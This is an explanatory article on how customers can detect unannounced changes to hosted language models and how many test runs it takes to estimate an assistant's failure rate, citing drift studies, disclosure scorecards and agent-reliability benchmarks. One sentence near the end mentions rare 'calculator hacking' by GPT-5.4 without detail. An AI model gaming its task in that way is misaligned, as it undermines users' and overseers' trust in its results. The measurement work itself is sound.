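Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots, whereas Facchini tested whether a single snapshot stays the same. In Facchini's task, models read a startup pitch and decided how much to invest, and only the founder's name and university varied. On 14 September 2025, `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` made 5,400 decisions. Exactly a year later, it made another 5,400 from identical prompts. Founders from elite universities received more money both times, but their advantage fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. Founders with French names had an advantage of 0.30 over those with White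 American names in the first run and none in the second. In a repeat five weeks later, the university advantage was 0.38, so the fall over the year was much larger than the short-term variation.

A joint test of nine effects gave *p* = 0.005, which is reasonably good evidence that the overall pattern changed. The evidence for any particular change is weaker, because none of the nine effects survived correction for multiple comparisons when the analysis treated the 36 founder names as the independent units. The first round didn't record which model name the server returned. Even with that record, the outputs alone couldn't show whether OpenAI had changed the servers running the model or switched to another model.

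Claude Fable 5.1 changed more in five weeks than GPT-4.1 did in a year. Its university advantage rose from 0.71 to 0.88, and this change remained significant after correction. However, Facchini repeated the test only once, and the server's speed changed partway through the second run, so the rise could be ordinary variation between runs.

The shop's 3% error rate from July is open to the same doubt. Even a careful measurement applies to a model on a particular date, and this matters for public claims too. In Facchini's case, three of the four models from 2025 were no longer available through the same route a year later.

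### What providers disclose

Unless a provider announces a change, customers have to infer it from the model's behaviour, sometimes with statistical tests. Abraham and Bucknall built the Silent Updates Scorecard to measure how much providers make public. Its 29 questions include whether a changelog covers changes in behaviour as well as new releases. The nine providers averaged 44.4%, with scores ranging from 8 of 37 points for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Abraham and Bucknall scored seven hosts on a separate set of four criteria, and six hosts met three of the four.

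The average gives equal weight to very different kinds of disclosure, so the individual answers are more informative. All nine providers offer versioned model names, eight keep a changelog, and seven publish numerical safety results. But only two flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes, and none offers a public way to check that an API response comes from the model described in the published evaluation.

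OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. The API offers dated snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, but the report doesn't specify which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic comes closest to specifying this. Its report on Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, although some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest values across several internal versions. Customers also have to trust that the model name in an API response is accurate.

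A host can tie a model's name more closely to the files behind it. Replicate, for example, labels each deployment with a hash, a code calculated from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that the deployed files are identical to the ones they tested.

One person scored all the providers using public documents and ordinary API access. The co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the providers independently. Restricted access to Meta's API during part of the study made some of its answers harder to verify. The scorecard measures what outsiders can confirm, so a low score isn't evidence that a provider has behaved badly.

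Independent testing could fill some of the gap, but Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine providers as restricting it in their terms of service. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which could plausibly cover benchmarking too. Counting both kinds as restrictions is a strict reading. Anthropic did enforce its clause in July 2025, when it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among its concerns. But such terms haven't stopped academic work. Facchini made 248,400 paid calls to models from five providers, including four of the five with the broader clauses.

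### Bugs, announced changes and deliberate degradation

Providers have ordinary reasons to change what they serve. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that the company retires old models as it launches safer and more capable ones. The Claude Code changes were meant to shorten waiting times, reduce the cost of resuming a session and make answers less wordy.

Providers say less about why they keep details private. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it doesn't usually share so much technical detail about its infrastructure, but that the scope and complexity of the three bugs justified an exception. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist formal disclosure rules because the rules would raise compliance costs, invite more audits and limit providers' freedom to make changes quietly.

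Many users suspected that Anthropic had deliberately weakened Claude. *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (Axios, April 2026) reported speculation that the company had done so to save money or to free computing power for its Mythos model. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic confirmed that it had lowered the default effort but denied both motives. It also wrote in 2025 that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and in 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models.

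The documented changes don't contradict those denials, but that depends on what "degrade" means. The three faults of 2025 and the deleted reasoning of 2026 were bugs. Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort, giving up some quality for speed, but it announced the change and users could undo it. The length limit was also deliberate, but Anthropic's tests hadn't led it to expect a loss of quality. A commenter quoted by InfoQ still thought it deceptive to publish benchmark results with one system prompt and then change the prompt without telling users.

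Another commenter doubted that waiting times were the real reason for deleting old reasoning, and suspected that Anthropic mainly wanted to cut its own costs. That motive is plausible, since Anthropic told Fortune that computing power was a constraint across the industry. But a motive isn't evidence of secret degradation, and Anthropic's detailed account of the bugs fits the symptoms users recorded. Outsiders still can't rule out secret degradation, because a bug, an announced cost-saving change and a secret one can all produce the same drop in a test score.

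## How can an outsider tell that a hosted model has changed?

The shop's staff can't inspect the provider's servers to find out why complaints rose in September, but they can resend their July prompts and compare the new answers with the old ones.

### Why two answers are not enough

In Hydari and Iqbal's refund example, the chance that two answers from an unchanged model match is the sum of the squared probabilities of the four steps, from looking up the order to denying the refund. That is 0.637² + 0.202² + 0.142² + 0.019², or 47%, so the answers differ 53% of the time. If the provider changes the model between July and September, and the probabilities become 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, a July answer and a September answer differ 60% of the time. A mismatch is nearly as likely without a change as with one, so the shop can learn almost nothing from it. Even at temperature 0, rounding on a busy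 server can change the answer.

The shop needs many answers from each month. Statisticians call comparing the two sets a two-sample problem. The tester draws one sample from *P*, the distribution of answers in July, and another from *Q*, the distribution in September. The tester then calculates the *p*-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if *P* = *Q*, and reports a change if it falls below a limit chosen in advance, often 5%. A test's power is the share of real changes it detects at that limit.

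### Repeating a benchmark

The most familiar approach is to rerun the same graded questions and compare the scores. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing the two averages discards most of the evidence, because both runs used the same questions. They count only the questions on which the runs disagree. If the model is no worse, each disagreement should be as likely to favor the earlier run as the later one.

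Suppose the shop has 1,000 marked requests. In September the assistant fails 30 that it handled correctly in July and correctly handles 15 that it failed in July, so its score drops by 1.5 points. If it gets about half the requests right, a tester who treats the two runs as independent will calculate a standard error of 2.2 points for the difference and dismiss the drop. But if the 45 changed results were equally likely to go either way, at least 30 of them would be new failures only 1.8% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the assistant got worse.

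Kübler and colleagues could detect drops as small as 0.3% with this method. They also recommend removing questions that are unlikely to change from right to wrong or back, since these make the test longer without helping to detect a decline. On one large benchmark, this cut the number of questions by almost half.

A benchmark measures something the shop cares about, but it scores each answer only as right or wrong. It can therefore miss a change that leaves the model making different mistakes at the same rate.

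### Comparing sampled text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text itself and need no marking. In their main experiments, a model continued 25 short passages from Wikipedia about ten times each, at temperature 1. They measured the similarity of two continuations of the same passage by counting the positions at which both have the same token. The test statistic is then:

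distance = (average similarity within sample 1) + (average similarity within sample 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

If two continuations from the same month, July or September, match at 12 positions on average, and a July continuation also matches a September one at 12, the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If the average between months falls to 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To decide whether a distance is large, Gao and colleagues simulated the distances that arise between two samples from the same model.

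At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models compressed or watermarked for the experiment (watermarking alters a model so that software can later recognise its text). It also detected brief further training more than half the time, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A tester therefore doesn't have to guess which subject a change affected.

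In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each of which was one model at one provider. All served Meta's Llama models, whose weights are published, so the researchers could use those weights to produce the reference sample. Eleven endpoints failed, and one of Perplexity's differed from the published model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. An outsider testing a closed model has no weights to run and must use answers saved from an earlier date as the reference. The test can then show that the service changed after that date, but not that it was right to begin with.

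A large distance also doesn't mean a large loss of quality. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. In some pairs, the two endpoints produced very different code but were wrong equally often.

### Tracking log probabilities

A sampled token carries little information about the probabilities it was drawn from. If a token's probability falls from 90% to 88%, ten draws will probably look much the same before and after. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which would show the fall directly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses these log probabilities. It sends the letter "x" as the prompt and requests one token of output.

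The tester repeats the request, for example ten times in July and ten times in September, and averages each token's log probability within each month. (APIs return only the top few tokens. If one is missing from a response, the method gives it the lowest log probability in that response.) With two tokens, the averages might be:

| Token | July average | September average | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
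| A | −0.10 | −0.13 | 0.03 |
| B | −2.40 | −2.20 | 0.20 |

The test statistic is the mean of the absolute differences, (0.03 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.115. In ordinary probabilities, token A has fallen from about 90% to 88% and token B has risen from about 9% to 11%.

Log probabilities fluctuate from one request to the next even when the model stays the same, so a difference of 0.115 is strong evidence of a change only if the server's fluctuations are usually small. A permutation test estimates how often fluctuation alone would produce a difference that large. The software pools all 20 responses, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and recomputes the statistic, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If the model hasn't changed, the labels "July" and "September" are arbitrary, and the real split should look like the random ones. If 300 of the shuffles give 0.115 or more, the *p*-value is 0.3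 and the difference could easily be noise. If only two do, the *p*-value is 0.002 and something has probably changed.

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open-weight models, some with as little as one step of further training. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a comparison involving an altered model gives a higher statistic than a comparison of the original with itself. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The costs are for running each method's prompts once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices.

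| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Benchmark of 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

Model equality testing scored low partly because the changes in this experiment were tiny, and a customer would never notice many of them. The intervals for the top two methods overlap considerably, so the clearest advantage of log probability tracking over the benchmark is its lower cost. Cost matters because a monitor has to keep running. DailyBench, a volunteer project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

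### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. With a 5% limit, hourly tests on one unchanged endpoint would produce about 438 false alarms a year, so they reported a change only when the statistic exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The shift in the worked example would have been far too small for them to report.

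The monitoring detected 37 suspected changes, on 29 of the monitored endpoints. About four-fifths of all monitored endpoints served open-weight models, judging from the number at each provider. If changes had been spread evenly across endpoints, about 30 of the 37 would have affected open-weight models. The actual number was 34, only slightly higher. Of the three changes to closed models, one was at xAI and two were at Azure. OpenAI's own 19 endpoints had none that crossed the threshold. The rate also varied widely between hosts of open-weight models. Fireworks had nine changes across 14 monitored endpoints, and Hyperbolic had none across eight. These results show that published weights don't guarantee a stable service, but they are weak evidence that open-weight services change more often than closed ones.

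The researchers call the changes "suspected" because they had no way to check them. They asked four of the providers about the changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

Detecting a change doesn't show what caused it or whether the answers got worse. New weights, a new system prompt and new chips can all change the same numbers. In one case, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the host had made a superficial change to how it turns tokens into text. The method can also miss changes that matter. A filter that acts only on certain topics would probably leave the response to "x" unchanged, and so would a change to the provider's chatbot that doesn't affect its API.

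Most endpoints don't support the method. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many providers, 710 endpoints responded to a test request and 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. Providers can also make monitoring harder. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for such requests to its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, but not through its own API.

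### Methods that need only text

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that gets much of the same sensitivity from ordinary output. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which the model's two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature 0, tiny rounding errors decide which one the model produces, so repeated requests return both. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing.

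Their theory explains why low temperatures help. For two tokens, their formula for the squared signal-to-noise ratio reduces to *p*(1 − *p*)δ²/*T*², where *p* is one token's probability, δ is the change in the gap between the two tokens' scores, and *T* is the temperature. If the tokens are tied, *p* is 0.5 and the ratio grows without limit as *T* approaches 0. If one token leads, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks much faster than *T*² and the ratio approaches 0, so an ordinary prompt at temperature 0 is a very poor detector of small changes.

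To find border inputs, the tester sends thousands of very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Using five border inputs with three requests each gave an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-only method cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. On real services, border inputs were found for 78% of 131 endpoints. Monitoring 53 endpoints from an earlier set for 23 days revealed eight lasting changes.

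One of the eight appears in a provider's changelog. In January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Chauvin notes in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that the company had announced this publicly, but a customer who missed the announcement would have had no other warning. The study of 131 endpoints left out those that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so its success rate may not apply to the most expensive closed models, some of which also don't let customers set the temperature.

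Border inputs differ from model to model, and the tester may have to search again after every change. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* by using the same prompts everywhere. They compare the first tokens of 800 short responses with an earlier set and add up the evidence over successive rounds, which lets them test repeatedly without many false alarms. In trials on their own server, the system detected a new model, new serving software and compressed weights in the next round, but it needed 18 rounds to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 it reported a change at the host Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The detection was correct, but it did not show that the model had become less capable.

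Customers who buy access through a reseller can compare the reseller's service with the developer's own API. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask both services to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. An audit takes 250 requests and costs less than five cents. It detected most substitutions among 16 models, but it could also give a false alarm when only the settings had changed. *AgentProv* (2026) applies a similar comparison to an agent's choice of tools. For the shop, that would mean tracking how often the assistant looks up the order before it issues a refund.

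### Testing an update before adopting it

The shop mainly wants to know whether refunds still work. Software developers check this kind of thing by rerunning a fixed set of regression tests after every change. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) argues that this practice needs rethinking for language models, because correctness is harder to define, small changes to a prompt can alter the result, and the same test can pass once and then fail. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a frozen set of important cases and past failures whenever the provider, model version, prompt or document collection changes. The tests check for new factual errors or weaker refusals and do not require identical text.

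*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) adds an acceptance gate, which blocks an update until it meets set thresholds. Each kind of risk has its own threshold, so a gain in one area can't hide a loss in another. In the paper's example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, format all of its structured data correctly and produce no security violations. The shop could set separate thresholds for plain refunds, discounted refunds and requests it should refuse.

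Separate thresholds are useful because an update that raises the average score can still make the model fail cases it used to pass. Sheng and Lu call these cases negative flips in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026). In five updates of small open-weight models, the new version failed between 10 and 17 of the programming problems in one test set that the old version had solved. No signal they tested for predicting negative flips worked best for every task and update. Most of the signals also require access to the model's internals or probabilities, so a customer of a closed model usually has to rerun the cases.

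There is little evidence that gates work in practice. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a four-week trial with more than 20 internal releases. The gate stopped a build that cited its sources badly, and no approved build later had to be withdrawn. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show how many bad releases would have got through without the gate. Chishti and colleagues tried their method on seven Claude models with 25 prompts and found that structured data broke more often than database or login code. One database function passed every test with Sonnet 4, then failed one test the next day. They suggest that an unannounced change to the servers was the cause, but with only three to five runs per prompt, chance explains the result equally well.

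Thresholds have the same weakness. If an assistant's true pass rate is 96%, a gate that requires more than 95% on 100 tests will block it 37% of the time. Regression tests also cover only the situations that someone thought to include. If none of the test orders are discounted, an assistant that refunds the list price instead of the price paid can pass.

A gate works only if the customer decides when to adopt the update. The shop can stay on its current snapshot while it tests a new one, at least until the provider retires the old one. It can't delay changes to the servers behind that snapshot or control when an alias moves to another model. To catch those changes, it could run a cheap monitor every hour and repeat the refund tests whenever the monitor detects a change. If discounted refunds fail more often, the shop can send them to staff that same day, even if it never learns what the provider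 did.

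## How many attempts does it take to know a failure rate?

Suppose the shop's refund tests consist of 300 requests, and the assistant gets nine of them wrong. That is a failure rate of 3%, but a different 300 requests could easily have produced five failures or fourteen. Testing more new requests would make the estimate more precise. The 3% also doesn't show whether the same nine requests would fail again tomorrow. To find that out, the shop would have to repeat them.

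### Two models that both score 90%

Let *p* be the chance that a model succeeds on one attempt at a task, and suppose that attempts are independent. The chance that all *k* attempts succeed is *p* multiplied by itself *k* times:

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and in every other case at least one succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Two hypothetical models both average 90% on ten tasks. The erratic model succeeds 90% of the time on each task, so its pass^4 is 0.9⁴ = 0.656 and its pass@4 is 1 − 0.1⁴ = 0.9999. The systematic model always solves nine tasks and never solves the tenth. Its pass^4 and pass@4 are both 1 on those nine and 0 on the tenth, for an average of 0.9.

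One run per task can't separate these models, since each would typically get about nine of the ten tasks right. A second run can reveal the difference, because the erratic model's two results disagree on 18% of tasks on average (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), while the systematic model's never do. With only ten tasks, however, the erratic model has a 14% chance of showing no disagreement, so a tester needs more tasks or more runs to be confident.

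Nobody can calculate pass^k from an average score, because 0.9⁴ is right for the erratic model and wrong for the systematic one. The tester has to estimate it for each task and then average. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) runs each task five times and raises the observed success rate to the power *k*. This is slightly optimistic. If four of five attempts succeed, it puts pass^2 at 0.8² = 0.64, but only six of the ten possible pairs of attempts contain two successes, which gives 0.60. Counting groups of attempts in this way removes the bias. For pass@k, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for *s* successes in *N* attempts:

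pass@k ≈ 1 − (*N* − *s* choose *k*) / (*N* choose *k*)

The fraction is the share of all groups of *k* attempts that contain only failures.

The right measure depends on what happens to the failed attempts. A programmer with good automatic tests can let the model try four times and keep whichever version passes, so pass@4 is the relevant figure. The shop's assistant pays out money on its first attempt, so pass^4 is more useful for the shop because it gives the chance that four customers with the same request all get the right refund.

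### Erratic and systematic failures in real tests

*AgentLens* (2026) ran the model GLM-5.1 five times through the same 32 programming scenarios. The model passed 15 scenarios every time (pass^5 of 0.47), failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16, so it passed 31 at least once (pass@5 of 0.97). Yet its overall quality score, on a scale of 0 to 100, had a standard deviation of only 0.94 between runs, which shows that a model can have a stable average while its results vary on half the scenarios.

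In other tests, most failures can be systematic. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at multi-stage analytical tasks. Of the 48 tasks in a group called "A-go", GLM-5.3-Flash solved 15 on every attempt (a pass^3 of 0.312), 11 on only some attempts and 22 on none. It therefore solved 26 at least once (a pass@3 of 0.542). It never solved any of the 18 tasks in another group, "B-divert". Three failed attempts can't prove that a task is impossible for a model, but they make it doubtful that one more would help.

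Agreement between attempts is not evidence that the answer is right. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about medical records, therefore separates cases that a system always gets right from cases in which it gives the same incorrect verdict on every attempt.

The two patterns need different fixes. A majority vote among several attempts can reduce erratic failures, as long as the right answer is the most common one. It doesn't help with a request that fails every time, so the shop would have to change its instructions or send such requests to staff. A test that every attempt fails is also worth checking, since the answer key may be wrong.

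Before counting failures, testers also have to decide which ones the model caused. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* leaves out runs that failed because of the infrastructure, such as a crashed test environment. That makes sense for comparing models, but a shop that wants to know how often customers don't get a refund should count those runs.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends two paired tests for judging whether a change has made an agent more reliable. One compares the tasks that moved into the group solved on every run with those that moved out. The other compares the number of successes on each task, so it can also detect an improvement from one success to two. Many published results don't contain enough data for either test. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) says that papers often report a success rate from a single run and rarely state how many runs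 they used.

### How far off a measured rate can be

Testers usually express their uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. The most familiar formula, for a measured failure rate *f* from *n* independent attempts, is:

*f* ± 1.96 × √(*f*(1 − *f*) / *n*)

For nine failures in 300 attempts, the formula gives a range of 1.1% to 4.9%. It assumes that measured rates follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around the true rate. That assumption is based on the central limit theorem, which applies to large samples.

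Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* against using the formula with fewer than a few hundred data points. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models whose true accuracy they had set. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model answers every question correctly, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which would mean that the tester is certain of its true accuracy.

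The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points is an average over true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the formula does much worse when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 1% and a tester makes 100 attempts, there is a 37% chance that nothing fails and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The "95%" interval then contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two easy replacements. The first is the Wilson interval, which includes every possible true rate within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one, with the standard error calculated from that possible rate. For the shop's nine failures, it runs from 1.6% to 5.6%. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it runs from a failure rate of 0% to 16%. The second is a Bayesian interval, which starts from the assumption that all rates are equally likely, updates on the results, and gives nearly the same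 answers in both cases. For benchmarks with thousands of questions, Bowyer and colleagues accept the familiar formula.

### When nothing fails

Suppose the assistant handles all 300 requests correctly. If its true failure rate is *f*, the probability of 300 successes in a row is (1 − *f*)³⁰⁰. At a rate of 1%, this is 4.9%, so a clean result would be unlikely but possible. In general, the highest rate that is still compatible with *n* clean attempts at the 95% level satisfies:

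(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so *f* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. A model that doesn't fail in 300 independent attempts could still have a failure rate of about 1%.

A tester can use the same reasoning to work out how many attempts rarer failures require. If one or two attempts fail, the tester needs a larger sample to rule out the same failure rate.

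| Failure rate to rule out | Attempts needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,500 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 475,000 | 630,000 |

The tester has to choose the number of attempts in advance, because someone who keeps testing after each failure until the failure rate looks low enough will declare bad systems safe more than 5% of the time.

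These numbers are a problem for anyone who wants to let an agent work unsupervised. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *New Paper* that in high-stakes work, an agent's unpredictability would stop mattering only at an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. Showing that an agent is this accurate would take 3,000 to 300,000 independent attempts without a failure. For failures as rare as the "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.4, a developer can sample real use on a scale that few outsiders can match.

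Measuring a rate takes more attempts than ruling one out. When failures are rare, precision depends mainly on how many the tester has seen. The interval extends about 65% of the measured rate in each direction with nine failures, and about 20% with 100. At a true rate of 3%, the shop would need roughly 3,300 requests to see 100 failures.

### More requests or more attempts?

The shop could reach 3,300 attempts by sending 11 requests 300 times each, but this would tell it little about the rest of its customers. Suppose a test uses *M* requests with *K* attempts at each. The standard error of the average then satisfies:

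(standard error)² = *B*/*M* + *W*/(*MK*)

*B*, the variance between requests, measures how much the chance of success differs from one request to another. *W*, the variance between attempts, is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over all requests. Extra attempts at the same requests shrink only the *W* term. The erratic model has a *B* of 0 and a *W* of 0.09, so repeating a request is as informative as trying a new one. The systematic model has a *B* of 0.09 and a *W* of 0, so repeating a request adds no information.

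Most models lie between these extremes. The next table shows four ways to allocate 1,000 attempts by an assistant with an average success rate of 90%, a *B* of 0.06 and a *W* of 0.03.

| Different requests | Attempts at each | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 7.8 |

Even infinitely many attempts at the same ten requests would leave a standard error of 7.7 points. Making two attempts at each of 500 requests is a good compromise because it loses little precision and gives some evidence of how much of the failure is erratic.

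Repeating the same requests is more useful when they are the only ones of interest. If the shop has ten refund cases that must never go wrong, hundreds of attempts at each can be worthwhile, because it doesn't matter how well those ten represent other requests. The standard deviation of 0.94 in *AgentLens* likewise measures how much the score varies when the same 32 scenarios are repeated, not how much it would change with 32 others.

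### Why related requests belong in groups

Suppose the shop's 300 test messages are 30 refund cases, each written in ten ways. At the extreme, all ten versions of a case succeed or fail together. The shop then has 30 independent results, and a test with no failures rules out only failure rates above about 10%.

The usual correction is a clustered standard error, which Bowyer and colleagues attribute to earlier work by Miller. If *y*ᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *ȳ* is the average over all *N* results, then:

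(clustered error)² = (ordinary error)² + (1/*N*²) × Σ (*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)(*y*ⱼ − *ȳ*)

The sum includes every pair of different results from the same group, counted in both orders. When results in a group tend to match, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. If three of the 30 cases fail in all ten versions and the rest never fail, the ordinary standard error is 1.7 percentage points and the clustered one is 5.5.

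This correction also needs plenty of data. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that clustered intervals were still unreliable on small tests. They prefer a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate, scattered around the overall rate the tester wants to estimate.

Several attempts at one prompt form a group, and so do several questions about one document. Attempts made close together in time can also share a cause of failure that isn't visible in the test set, such as the sticky misrouting of Claude requests in 2025. Spreading a test over several days reduces this problem, but it also gives the provider more time to change something.

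### The Princeton study of agent reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University studied agent reliability by running agents repeatedly and measuring more than whether each run succeeded. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
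|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Types of action | How similar the mix of actions is between runs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | How similar the sequence of actions is between runs |
| Consistency | Resources | How steady the cost, time and number of API calls are |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
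| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and field names change, relative to normal |
| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy on reworded instructions, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success has a higher confidence score than a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | One minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
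| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks with no rule violation |
| Safety | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

The final version covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up from 14 in the February 2026 version. Six are from OpenAI (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.2 at two settings), four from Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash), and five from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7).

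The agents worked on two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In the airline tasks, an agent deals with a simulated customer. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. They also gave the agents five rewordings of each task and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent for its confidence on a scale of 0 to 100.

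Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the results, averaged over the two benchmarks. Across the 15 agents, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, calibration from 0.36 to 0.93, and discrimination from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied more in the order they took them. Most handled broken tools well, while the effect of rewording differed widely between models.

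Older articles may quote an outcome consistency of 30% to 75%, which comes from the February version. An error in the original formula gave a score of zero to any task whose runs did not all have the same result. The current formula gives partial credit, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable.

### Has reliability improved less than accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy improved greatly. The table compares older and newer models using the tracker's pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and, for Gemini, *Provider*.

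| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, τ-bench | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, τ-bench | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GAIA | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
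| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

Calibration improved in all three comparisons, but discrimination fell in the two involving Gemini. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence is closer to its actual success rate than its predecessor's was, but it is less useful for identifying which tasks failed. The discrimination figures for τ-bench are rough because they are based on only 26 tasks.

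The τ-bench results also suggest that GPT-5.5 has far fewer systematic failures than GPT-5.2 but about as many erratic ones. The paper describes five runs of each of the 26 tasks, but the results fit three. GPT-5.5's 79.5%, for example, is 62 successes in 78 attempts, and no whole number of successes in 130 attempts rounds to it. If each task was run three times, the accuracy and consistency scores imply that GPT-5.2 failed seven or eight tasks every time and had mixed results on six, while GPT-5.5 failed two or three every time and had mixed results on five.

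If those 78 attempts were independent, the standard error of GPT-5.5's accuracy would be 4.6 percentage points. Grouping them by task raises it to about 7. The 95% interval then extends roughly 14 points each way, so small gaps between models on this benchmark are very weak evidence that one is more accurate than another.

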